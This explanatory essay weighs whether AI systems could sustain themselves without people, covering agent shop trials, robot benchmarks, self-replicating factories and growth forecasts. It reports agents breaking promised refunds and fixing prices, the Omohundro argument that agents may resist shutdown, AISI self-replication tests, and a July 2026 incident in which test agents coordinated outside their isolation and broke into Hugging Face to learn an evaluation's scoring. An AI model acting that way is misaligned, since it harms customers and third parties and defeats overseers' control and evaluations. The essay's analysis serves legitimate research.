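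Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the original tests, with an average final worth of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the simulation. But Sonnet's runs varied widely. In one, it treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, and its attempts to restock the machine failed. Checking the stock again the next morning would have fixed this small error. Instead, Sonnet decided to close the business, and when the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to report a financial crime to the FBI. Most of the breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's context window filling up, so running out of memory doesn't explain them.

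Later models have been far steadier. Andon Labs's Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. In February 2026, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with about $8,000 on average. The agent stayed in business for the year but missed most of the available profit, since Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000.

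Anthropic and Andon Labs tested the pursuit of a long-term goal with real money in Project Vend. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. It found suppliers for unusual requests, but it also sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. At one point it told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The business started with about $1,000 and was worth less than $800 by the end.

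In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used newer models, better software and additional shops in New York and London. Claudius now rarely had a week in which it sold at a loss. The company had added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but it approved most requests for lenient treatment, and the two agents sometimes exchanged messages about eternity through the night. According to Anthropic, procedures helped more. Claudius did better once the checking step of the loop was compulsory and it had to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

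Employees could still talk the agents into bad deals. Claudius was ready to sign a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price, until someone pointed out that a 1958 law bans onion futures in the United States. People also did all the physical work in both phases, including stocking the fridge. The trials show that an agent can keep a modest business going for months when it has good procedures and people to correct it. A population of agents without people would have no customers trying to trick it, but it would also have no people to catch its mistakes.

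### Where goals come from

Claudius ran a shop because Anthropic told it to. A goal can come from an instruction like this, or from training that rewards certain results. An agent can also derive smaller goals from a larger one, such as finding steel to keep the turbines turning. Some philosophers and biologists think that goals in the full sense come instead from a living thing's need to keep itself alive.

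This last view belongs to the enactive tradition in the study of mind, which grew out of work by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela in the 1970s. Its argument about goals runs roughly as follows:

1. A living thing continually rebuilds itself, and it dies if it stops.
2. Some conditions therefore help it to continue and others threaten it, whatever any observer thinks.
3. This gives the organism something at stake, so conditions can be good or bad for the organism itself.
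4. Goals of one's own depend on having something at stake.
5. A computer program doesn't rebuild itself and loses nothing when it fails, so its goals belong to whoever built or uses it.

On this view, a bacterium that swims towards sugar has a goal of its own, but a chess program that beats the world champion doesn't. The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo added in 2005 that self-production isn't enough. The organism must also be able to detect when it is drifting towards danger and respond before it dies.

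Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, puts a related idea into mathematics. An organism has a built-in expectation of the conditions it should find itself in, such as a normal body temperature, and it acts to make the expectation come true. The theory measures how far an observation o departs from it by the surprise,

−ln p(o)

where p(o) is the probability that the organism's expectations give to o. Suppose a station's controller expects the bearing to be at a safe temperature with probability 0.95 and overheated with probability 0.001. A safe reading has a surprise of 0.05 and an overheated one 6.9, so the controller will open the cooling valve. Full versions of the theory also reward actions that reduce uncertainty, such as taking a second reading.

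The formula works equally well whether evolution or an engineer supplied the expectations, so we can't use it alone to distinguish a system's own goals from goals that came from someone else. Di Paolo and other enactive thinkers have similarly objected that the theory leaves out what makes living systems different. Defenders can answer that only a living thing's expectations describe what it needs to exist.

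The enactive argument plausibly explains why things matter to animals, but it is a much weaker reason to think that AI can't become self-sufficient. Current models do seem to fail its test, since a model's weights are equally safe whether or not it solves a problem. But a population of machines that mined its own quartz and built its own chips would come close to meeting the first condition, because it would continually rebuild itself and would stop existing if it failed to. If the enactive view is right, such a population might acquire goals of its own by becoming self-sufficient. It wouldn't need them beforehand, because an instruction to keep the turbines running would be enough.

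A system can cause harm whether or not its goal is its own. A missile destroys its target even though people chose that target. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that very different goals lead to some of the same sub-goals, because almost anything is easier to achieve with more resources and harder after being switched off. An agent might therefore resist a shutdown even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake, which is why this argument features in most scenarios of AI takeover.

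Vending-Bench 2 offers a small example of harmful sub-goals. Its instructions told the agent to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and didn't pay it, and in a version with competing sellers it arranged to fix prices. Nobody asked for either, but both served its goal. The instructions more or less encouraged ruthlessness, so this shows what sub-goals an agent can derive from a badly worded goal, but is only weak evidence of how it would behave with a carefully worded one.

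### The agents of July 2026

The most serious case so far began in a cybersecurity evaluation. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to attack it. An independent investigation published by METR in August found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

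METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked, more than stealing the answers. This looks like a sub-goal of their assigned task, because learning how the scorer worked was a way to get a better score. Their behaviour can be explained without supposing that they wanted anything for themselves or were trying to survive.

The incident is strong evidence that agents can persist and coordinate outside their instructions. Hundreds of agents worked together for about three days without a person assigning the work. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The company reports that its documented work on safety and alignment grew markedly faster after it responded to the incident.

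It is weaker evidence that agents could run anything for a year. An attack can succeed even if only one attempt works. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or 99.9%. Upkeep requires consistent success, because one bad repair can wreck a turbine however many good ones came before it. Large numbers of agents can therefore be dangerous well before any one of them could be trusted to run a power station alone. The 700 agents also depended on chips, electricity and cooling that people maintained throughout.

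## Joining the parts and counting the people still needed

A system can do well in separate tests of reasoning, memory, robot skill and persistence and still fail at an ordinary chore, such as adding oil to a bearing at the hydroelectric station. The chore requires the system's layers to pass information to one another.

1. A gauge sends the oil level to the harness, which turns it into a line of text for the language model.
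2. The model checks its notes and finds that the level has dropped as far in a week as it usually does in a month. It suspects a leak.
3. It writes a plan: inspect the floor, fetch the oil can, open the filler cap, pour until the gauge reads full, close the cap.
4. It sends each step to the robot controller, which turns the words and the camera images into joint movements.
5. The model checks a new photograph and gauge reading, and saves a note of how much oil it used.

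Information can be lost each time it changes form. The gauge shows the oil level but not the film of oil on the floor. The instruction "open the filler cap" gives the arm no information about how tight the cap is. If the robot pours in the wrong oil and the note reads only "topped up bearing 3", the system may look in the wrong place for the cause when the bearing overheats.

### A language model that calls robot skills

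One way to join the layers is to let a general language model use a robot's skills as tools, much as it uses a web browser. The model calls a skill such as "go to", "pick up" or "pour", separate software carries out the movement, and the model gets back a photograph or a short message. Some skills are vision-language-action networks, and others are ordinary programs that calculate a path for the arm. Engineers can install a better language model without retraining the skills, and they can read the list of calls to see where a job went wrong.

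Most of the performance loss happens between skills. In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained household skills on recordings of human operators and tested them in simulation. When each skill began from a position taken from the recordings, the robot picked up its object in 28 of 29 attempts and opened the door in all seven. An agent then combined the same skills to do ten chores, three times each, with every skill starting wherever the last one had left the robot. The robot completed 19.5% of the steps on average and almost never finished a chore.

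A skill can succeed and still leave the robot badly placed for the next one. The robot may stop where it can see the oil can but not reach it, or open a door that hides the object it needs. Rui and his colleagues tried a stricter check that required the target to be within arm's reach before the robot moved on. This caught more bad positions and fixed one chore, turning on a radio. Most failures remained because the skills had rarely been trained on untidy starting positions. The percentages are rough, since they come from only thirty runs that one person scored from video, but the difference from the separate tests is too large to be chance.

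### One network from camera to motor

A single network can instead take in the camera images and the instruction "top up bearing 3" and output the joint movements directly. Engineers train such a network end to end, meaning that they adjust all its weights together according to how good the final movements are. Because the scene isn't converted into words along the way, the network can use details that nobody has a name for, such as how the oil reflects light as the can empties.

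It mostly loses history. A network that receives only the last few seconds of video can't determine from a closed cap whether it has already poured the oil or hasn't started.

The robot's errors compound because a slightly wrong movement puts the arm in a position that the training recordings don't cover, where the next movement is likely to be worse. If the network has a 0.1% chance at each step of straying from those recorded positions, and every later step is then wrong, it will make about 5 wrong steps on average in a task of 100 steps and about 19 in a task of 200. Doubling the length therefore nearly quadruples the errors. The network also produces no list of intermediate decisions for an engineer to read after a spill.

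### LeCun's design

Yann LeCun proposed a third arrangement in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which set out a design and reported no experiments. It has six modules. For the oil chore, they would work roughly like this:

- Perception estimates the present state of the bearing, the can and the arm.
- The world model predicts what state would follow from each possible movement.
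- The cost module gives each state a number, low for a full bearing and a dry floor and high for a spill. Part of it is fixed in advance, and part learns to predict future costs.
- The actor searches for the series of movements with the lowest total cost.
- Short-term memory holds past and predicted states along with their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the job, for instance by making perception attend to the oil level.

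In symbols, the actor chooses movements a₁ to a_T to minimise

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where each state sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

Here C is the cost and f is the world model. The robot can carry out the first movement, look again and repeat the search, so a wrong prediction needn't spoil the whole job. LeCun also allowed for a quick mode in which the actor reacts without searching, which would suit a problem like an overheating bearing.

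Perception has to summarise the scene, and the planner can't use anything the summary leaves out, such as a smell of burning. Errors in the world model are more dangerous than they look, because the search favours plans the model rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake. If the model wrongly predicts that oil poured from a metre up will land in the filler hole, the actor may pour from there to save time.

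V-JEPA 2, the Meta model that moved objects in unfamiliar laboratories, uses a world model in this way, but people gave it pictures of the result they wanted. LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to break a long job into smaller goals. That is a large gap if a machine is to run a power station, though language models can already break jobs down fairly well.

### Comparing the designs

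*LADDER* (2026) is a benchmark of 145 robot tasks that can be used to compare a network working alone with systems in which a language model directs the robot. The tasks range from moving one object to making ten placements. Longer tasks extend shorter ones in the same kind of scene, so they differ almost only in length. The table shows each system's success rate in simulation and what that rate would be if every placement succeeded as often as in the one-placement tasks.

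| System | 1 placement | 2 placements | 5 placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 85.4% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Expected from its one-placement rate | – | 73% | 45% |
| Network with planner and checker | 80.2% | 58.4% | 8.3% |
| Expected from its one-placement rate | – | 64% | 33% |

The network alone did far worse than chance failures accumulating over several steps would explain. It had trained on recordings of short tasks, so instructions with several parts were unfamiliar. This is evidence against how companies now train such networks more than against end-to-end training in principle, though nobody could record every combination of chores. Adding a planner that gave the network one placement at a time, and a second model that checked a photograph before the next placement, solved most of the problem for two placements but not for five.

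GPT-6 Astra did best, succeeding about 62% of the time. It called programmed movements one by one instead of using a learned network. But the simulator gave it exact distances that would have to be estimated with a real camera, and the clock stopped while the model was processing. The model was also slow and expensive to run.

Tests on real arms also suggest that planners help. In *LADDER*, the network alone finished 1.2% of the longer tasks on one arm and 5.6% on another. Adding a planner raised success to between 31% and 58.3%. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) found that even a crude planner often beat a network alone, but that harder tasks needed a more careful design. Planners also help a robot recover. In *VoLo* (2026), a system with a planner recovered in 38 of the 70 attempts in which something went wrong (54%), while the network π0.5 alone recovered in 11 of 86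 (13%).

Even a good plan fails if the arm keeps dropping things. In *LADDER*, the learned networks' mistakes at individual placements held back the combined systems more than bad plans did. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which tested four learned controllers on a cheap real arm, likewise found that unstable movement was a dominant cause of failure. For now, a language model with separate skills looks like the best option for the station, because it does better on long jobs and leaves a record that other machines could use to find faults without engineers.

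### General models in charge of robots

Andon Labs, the company behind the vending-machine tests, used a robot without hands so that difficulty handling objects would not affect the results. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models by having them control a small wheeled robot and asking them to deliver butter. The models could drive, turn, take photographs, read a map and exchange messages with people. Each model tried each of six tasks five times. Three people attempted the same tasks without knowing the building or the tasks beforehand. Andon Labs's account, *LLM robots can't pass butter*, says they steered the robot from a computer, as the models did.

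The people completed 95% of the tasks on average, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%. The robot and its controls were evidently good enough, so the failures came from the models. When the customer had moved from the place marked on the map, no model ever noticed and asked where to go. When Sharrock's team limited each trip to four metres, the models tended to pick points in a straight line towards the kitchen, regardless of the walls. One model drove the robot over the edge of some stairs while moving closer to photograph them.

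Some of these failures were lapses in manners, such as leaving before the customer had taken the butter. Those wouldn't matter at a station without people, but getting lost would matter a great deal. The models date from 2025, though, and another robot experiment shows how quickly such results can go out of date.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) gave eight employees, none of them robotics experts, a day to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. The four with access to Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, and the four without it finished six. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks both teams completed. Claude Opus 4.1 had tried the job alone but got stuck connecting to the robot.

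Less than a year later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the programming tasks with no team to help it. It took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to do the four tasks that both teams had completed, whereas the team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball but knocked the ball off course, whereas people steering by hand learned to nudge it home. A researcher with more robotics experience did write a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of it.

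The comparison covers writing software for a robot that could already walk, which is much easier than building one or teaching it to balance. A researcher still plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction, and approved commands and each move to the next task. In the 2025 trial, Claude's team told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds towards a table less than five metres away, and the organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off.

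### Five levels of embodied AGI

In *Toward Embodied AGI*, Wang and Sun (2025) propose a scale for the combined system, modelled on the levels of automated driving. They judge a robot by its range of senses and outputs, how humanlike its cognition is, how fast it responds, and how well it copes with new places and tasks. Humanlike cognition includes self-awareness, an understanding of social relationships, memory for skills and the ability to revise old memories.

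| Level | What the robot can do | Equivalent in driving |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | One kind of task, such as grasping, even in unfamiliar places | Controlling speed |
| L2 | Break an instruction into simple actions it already knows | Parking |
| L3 | Many kinds of task, but not reliably when they are wholly new | Motorway driving while a person monitors |
| L4 | A broad range of new tasks, accurately and in real time | Most driving, with a little human intervention |
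| L5 | Everyday tasks of all kinds, with humanlike social understanding | All driving, with no human intervention |

In May 2025, Wang and Sun placed current systems between L1 and L2. The planners that call robot skills fit L2's description quite well, but their success rates are too low to say they have mastered it. L3 would require robots to react quickly while handling very different kinds of work. Astra's best result came with the clock stopped, so it doesn't show that Astra can react quickly.

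The scale is a poor guide to self-sufficiency even at its top level, L5. That level requires an understanding of human emotions, which isn't needed to run a turbine. An L5 robot could also do every household job without help and still depend on a technician to replace its motors.

### The man inside the machine

In 1770, Wolfgang von Kempelen built the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing figure, to impress the Empress Maria Theresa. A chess master hidden inside made it move its pieces, catch opponents who cheated and answer questions in three languages by pointing at letters.

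Kyambadde (2023), in *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, a philosophy thesis, uses the Turk to ask what a machine needs besides the right output. The argument is as follows:

1. Intelligent behaviour requires the right output, but a lucky guesser can produce that too.
2. The output must therefore also respond to the actual problem, come from a reliable method, and be the system's own work.
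3. The Turk responded to its opponents' moves, and a chess master's method is reliable.
4. But the work was the chess master's, so the Turk was not intelligent.

Kyambadde gives the example of a student, Johnny, who wears a camera in an algebra exam and hears the answers from Sandy through an earpiece. Every answer is right, but the exam has measured Sandy's ability in algebra. Similarly, the Turk would have been no more intelligent if the chess master had controlled it from another room.

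Hidden human help disqualifies a claim about a machine, even when the performance is flawless. The audience would have seen the same game whether the figure or the man chose the moves, so the game was no evidence for either. One could reply that the man was part of the system, and Kyambadde accepts that the two together showed humanlike intelligence. Likewise, a company that cleans kitchens with remotely operated robots can truthfully say that its service works, but the clean kitchens don't show that the robots would manage alone.

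Kyambadde also disqualifies a Turk whose maker foresaw every position and programmed a reply to each. That may be right for testing intelligence, but it is too strict for testing self-sufficiency. If everyone died, the remotely controlled Turk would stop, but the programmed one would keep playing because its program, like old training data, is help that people have already given.

### Withdrawing the help

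Evaluators can find out what human help a system still needs by listing every kind it receives, withdrawing each one in turn and recording what stops working.

| Human input | Example | How to withdraw it | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | The researcher in the trial by Ilie and colleagues typed the instruction | Give one standing instruction, then nothing | Whether the system finds its next job |
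| Data | Operators record demonstrations | Supply no new recordings | Which new jobs it learns from its own attempts |
| Labels | People judge whether a shirt is neatly folded | Let the system grade its own work | How often its grades are wrong |
| Resets | Sharrock and colleagues began each task with the robot in the same place and sufficiently charged | Leave everything where it ends up | Hours until the robot gets stuck |
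| Remote control | An operator frees a trapped arm | Cut the operators' connection | Jobs the system abandons |
| Repair | A technician replaces a motor | Keep technicians out | Robots still working each week |
| Permission | A researcher approves commands | Approve everything in advance | Wrong or harmful actions |
| Payment | A company buys electricity and parts | Stop all purchases | What runs out first |

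One kind of help can make up for the loss of another. If remote operators also tidy up after the robot, withdrawing the people who do resets will seem to make no difference. After the eight separate trials, the evaluator should therefore withdraw all eight inputs at once, then restore one at a time to see which gets the system working again. Including a normal run for comparison, the whole procedure takes 18 runs, compared with 256 to test every combination of the eight inputs.

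The runs also have to last long enough for failures to appear. A robot without operators may stop within hours, but one without technicians may work until a motor wears out months later. Spare parts, full batteries and prepaid computing time can all delay a failure, so the evaluator should count these stocks at the start.

Permission and payment should be judged differently from the other ways a system depends on people. A missing approval, like the insurer's rule at the power station, doesn't show that a system lacks ability. The evaluator approves everything in advance, so the trial should take place at a closed site where a wrong action can't hurt anyone. Without people, the system would have no bills to pay, but it would also lose the work its payments had bought from miners and grid engineers. The evaluator should therefore trace each payment to the labour it buys, much of which is done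 further up the supply chain.

Spectators who looked inside the Turk's cabinet would have seen wheels and cogs placed there to mislead them. A modern evaluator should therefore look beyond the robot and check staff rosters, contractors' invoices and every network connection through which someone could send a command.

### A million robots

Brief help is easy to dismiss. A robot that needs a person for five minutes in every eight hours works alone for 99% of the time, and its maker might reasonably call it autonomous. Suppose there are a million of them. The number of people busy helping at any moment is

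robots × minutes of help ÷ minutes of work = 1,000,000 × 5 ÷ 480 ≈ 10,400

If the robots work day and night, the helpers must cover all 168 hours of the week. At 40 hours per person, the fleet needs 10,417 × 168 ÷ 40, or roughly 44,000 employees, before allowing for holidays and breaks.

| Each robot needs five minutes of help every | People busy at any moment | Employees on 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|
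| 8 hours | 10,400 | 44,000 |
| 80 hours | 1,040 | 4,400 |
| 800 hours | 104 | 440 |

The five minutes is an assumption, and interventions could take much longer. Generalist's hour-long run with car parts couldn't rule out a rate of three interventions an hour for each robot. At that rate, with five minutes per intervention, a million robots would keep 250,000 people busy at any given time. Covering the whole week would take more than a million employees, slightly more than one per robot.

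A tenfold fall in the intervention rate cuts the staff tenfold only if the remaining interventions take no more time than before. Engineers tend to fix the easy problems first. If the remaining problems took 20 minutes each, the fleet would need about 17,500 employees rather than 4,400. Problems can also occur together. If a faulty software update stopped 10,000 robots at once, or 1% of the fleet, 1,040 helpers would need about 48 minutes to restart them all, even if nothing else went wrong.

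For an employer, going from 44,000 helpers to 4,400 is a triumph. It makes much less difference to whether the fleet could do without people. Suppose each robot gets stuck at random, once every eight hours on average, and stays stuck until somebody frees it. If all the helpers vanished, the share still working after t hours would be

e^(−t/8)

Half of the million robots would have stopped after five and a half hours, and after five days the expected number still working would be less than one. If the robots needed intervention a tenth as often, the same decline would take about 46 days.

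The robots could last much longer if they freed one another. This would take only about 1% of the fleet's time, but the robots would have to be able to do what the helpers do. At the original rate of one problem every eight hours, they would have to solve 99.94% of one another's problems for half the fleet to be working after a year, even if none of them ever wore out.

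## Testing whether it could maintain and copy itself

Unlike the robots in that example, real robots wear out, so a fleet that has to last will need new motors, new chips and eventually new robots, all supplied by mines and factories that run without people.

Copying an AI's software is far easier than copying its machinery, because it requires only access to another computer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on the skills they would need to spread copies of themselves across the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that success rates on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but that AISI thought models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the skills improved only in controlled,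 simplified settings, and even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could copy itself in practice. The results date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

A model that copied itself would still be running on machines that people power and repair. The harder test, which SUN MEDIA's *AI獨立性挑戰* (2026) describes well, is whether AI could itself provide what its copying depends on, such as electricity, hardware and repairs.

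### Von Neumann's machine

Sceptics once argued that no machine could build a copy of itself. The machine would need a description of itself, and since that description would be part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever.

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to tackle the problem seriously, according to Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a NASA summer study from 1980. His simplest design avoids the endless regress:

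1. The machine moves about in a "sea" of spare parts and reads instructions from a tape.
2. It picks up a part, checks whether the tape calls for it, and throws it back if not.
3. It joins the right parts together until it has built a second machine with a blank tape.
4. It copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the new machine on.

The machine obeys the tape while it builds and merely duplicates it at the end, so the tape never has to describe itself.

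That answers the logical objection, but the design assumes that its parts are supplied. Freitas and Gilbreath illustrate the problem with a robot that is complete except for a fuse. A second robot that inserts the fuse has "reproduced", though it has done almost nothing. Copying a model onto somebody else's server is reproduction of roughly this kind, because the server lacks only the model file.

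### How much of itself a factory can make

Engineers at the NASA study proposed a factory that would not need a supply of ready-made parts. The 100-ton "seed" factory would land on the Moon, dig up soil, turn it into parts and assemble more of itself. Whether this could work depends on closure, the share of its own needs that the factory can meet. Freitas and Zachary (1981) asked whether such a factory could handle all the matter, generate all the energy and supply all the information that its own construction required. It must also make enough of every part, and fast enough. For example, a factory that makes three bearings a year lacks full closure if its power station wears out twelve in that time.

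Closure is hard to reach because a machine that fills one gap may open another. Suppose the factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind calls for an average of r further kinds that aren't yet on the list. Those call for more in turn, so the full list has

1,000 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − r)

kinds of part, provided r is below 1. At r = 0.5 the list stops at 2,000, and at r = 0.9 it stops at 10,000. At r = 1 or above it never stops, and the factory can't make all its own parts.

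The factory also needs enough of each chemical element. For one element, the kilograms of soil it must process to make a kilogram of new factory are

R = O / (E × I)

O is the element's share of the factory, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that processing recovers. If an element makes up 1% of the factory but 0.01% of the soil, and processing recovers 93% of it, R is about 108. The element with the highest R determines the total amount of soil needed, since the same soil can supply all the others. Freitas and Zachary calculated this for three mixtures of materials.

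| What the factory consists of | Elements needed | Soil per kilogram of factory, for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The materials that US industry used in the 1970s | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| An average mixture of the minerals people consume, apart from fuel | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 kg |

All three passed 90% closure with 2 to 14 kilograms of soil, so nearly all the digging was for the last 10%. Designers can therefore save a lot of work by using only a few, common elements.

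Freitas and Zachary thought it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% closure and import the rest from Earth. Engineers call such imports "vitamin parts", because the system needs only small amounts of them but can't do without them. Microelectronics, precision instruments and ball bearings are typical examples. Relying on such imports is a problem for an AI, which runs on microelectronics, and equally for the hydroelectric station. A later engineering paper, *Are self replicating machines feasible*, argues that self-replication requires nearly 100% closure, including the tools that make the parts.

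Industry on Earth as a whole already makes all its own machines, but people work at every stage. Freitas and Zachary noted that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be, and it still seems to be unknown.

### From quartz to spare parts

Silicon for chips comes from quartz. The crucibles that hold the molten silicon require exceptionally pure quartz, much of which comes from around one town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Some mines are already highly automated. In Western Australia, iron ore companies run driverless trucks and supervise them from Perth, many hundreds of kilometres away. But mechanics still have to repair the trucks, and small quartz mines have less to gain from automation than vast iron ore pits.

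Computers control the furnaces that grow silicon crystals and the saws that slice them into wafers, while people service the equipment. Lithography machines then print circuit patterns on the wafers with light. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced type. Each machine has around 100,000 parts, and ASML sells a few dozen a year. Their assembly is poorly suited to automation because a robot would get little practice at any one task and would save the company few hours of labour.

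Chip factories, or fabs, are probably the most automated link in the chain. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has between 2,000 and 5,000 machines in each plant and uses AI to manage them, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help*. During the pandemic, only the equipment engineers needed to be on site. A self-sufficient AI would have to take over their work. According to a TSMC job advertisement, they maintain the machines, diagnose faults and fix them. The job requires a degree but no experience, so new engineers must learn much of it in the fab. TSMC has 83,825 employees in total, according to TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*.

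In data centres, recovering from hardware failures is more automated than replacing the broken parts. Meta reported in 2024 that during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Hardware faults caused most of the stoppages. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, because software restarted the job, but technicians still replace the failed chips.

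Power supply follows the same pattern. Many hydroelectric stations run with nobody on site until something breaks, and then a crew drives out.

Robot factories still need a lot of people. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take around 40,000 workers to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. They also found that most parts wouldn't run short. The world already makes tens of billions of bearings a year, for example. The tightest supply is of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Even if humanoid makers bought all of them, current output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

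An "unmanned" factory can increase its output per employee and still need more people. In 1980, the Japanese company Fanuc announced a plant where robots would make robots almost without human intervention. Freitas and Zachary report that Fanuc planned for $70 million of output in the first year with 100 supervisory staff, and $300 million five years later with 200. The staff would double even though output per employee would more than double.

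An evaluator could trace one spare part, such as the station's bearing, back through the grinding machine, steel, ore and electricity needed to make it. For each stage, they could ask whether machines have ever run it for a month with nobody on site, and how long the stocks would last if it stopped.

### Two hundred inputs

A chain with high scores at every link can still be very likely to break. Suppose the AIs depend on 200 essential inputs, from crucibles to gear oil, and the chance that machines can supply any given one without people is 99%. If the inputs are independent, the chance that machines can supply all of them is

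0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

On average, two inputs would be missing. For a 50% chance of having every input, the AIs would need about a 99.65% chance of having each one.

However, the inputs are unlikely to be independent. If the same general-purpose robot does the difficult part of every job, success at one job makes success at the others more likely. In the extreme case, where all 200 succeed or fail together, the chance of getting all of them is 99%. With 200 specialised machines, each with its own maker and faults, the chance is closer to the 13% for independent inputs. So it matters whether companies automate with general robots or specialised ones, even if both replace the same number of workers.

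A missing input also takes time to do damage. The station could run for years on a warehouse of gear oil, and the AIs might find a substitute before the oil ran out. They would have much less time if the missing input was a part that failed every week.

### Enough robots, lasting long enough

Cotra's rough figure for current production was 10,000 humanoids a year. If output doubles every year, the total number built after n years is

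10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

This reaches a million after about 6.7 years and 100 million after about 13.3.

Some of those robots will have worn out, but this matters less during such rapid growth, because about half of all the robots ever built come from the latest year. If each lasted three years, about seven-eighths of the total would still be working.

A million robots need 100,000 replacements a year if each lasts ten years, but 52 million if each lasts only a week. Lee told Cotra that if an AI civilisation needed only a thousand bodies, it could manage with robots that broke down weekly by constantly repairing or replacing them. He thinks it would need far more bodies, though.

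To sustain itself, a fleet also needs robots that last long enough, on average, to do the work of building their successors, including a share of the mining, chipmaking and power supply that this requires. If that work took 2,000 hours per robot, a robot working day and night would have to last about twelve weeks to replace itself. Nobody has measured how many hours a humanoid would actually need.

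Denain and Rivière considered how fast production of humanoid robots could grow if the robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They looked at past emergencies such as the Second World War, when US fighter production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold. They also looked at how long new factories take to build, which is six to nine months in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck. These estimates assume that people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots.

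Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes instead that AI and robots can do all the work. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to calculate how fast the economy could grow if it put its output into making more of itself. Using the 2017 tables for the United States, which cover 402 industries, he estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output in about a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included.

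An invented example shows why the answer differs so much from ordinary growth. Suppose machines worth $100 produce $100 of goods a year, after paying for materials and energy. If people consume $80 and another $15 replaces worn-out machines, the stock of machines grows by 5% a year and takes 14 years to double. If nobody consumes anything, it grows by 85% a year and doubles in a little over a year. Today's economy couldn't grow like that because there would be nobody to staff the extra factories, a limit that Binder's economy avoids by manufacturing its workers.

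The start would be slower, because the robots and automated factories don't exist yet. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Forethought's interview with him, adds that cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy. That agrees with the robot calculation above, where three-year lifetimes did little harm.

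Chip factories, or fabs, would be a severe test of these estimates. SemiWiki reports that, according to TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, a fab takes two to three years to build and one or two more to reach full output, with no shortcuts. If the economy doubled every year, it would be 4 to 8 times as large by the time a fab begun today was built, and 8 to 32 times as large by the time the fab reached full output. Such delays don't rule out yearly doubling, but someone would have to start building fabs for the larger economy while the economy was still much smaller.

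Binder's calculation is more useful for estimating the speed of growth than for judging closure. The tables show how much each industry buys, but not whether a machine could do the work. They also measure everything in dollars, so a cheap part looks unimportant even if a lithography machine can't run without it. Binder is right that large rises in the cost of mining would hardly slow growth, because mining is only about 1% of output. But if the mines stopped, the rest of the economy would also stop once stocks ran out.

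### Ten years, fifty years or never

All these growth estimates assume robots that can already do the work. Cotra and Lee disagree about when such robots will exist and whether people will still be indispensable after that. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, and she added in Planned Obsolescence that it might exist within five years of January 2026. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

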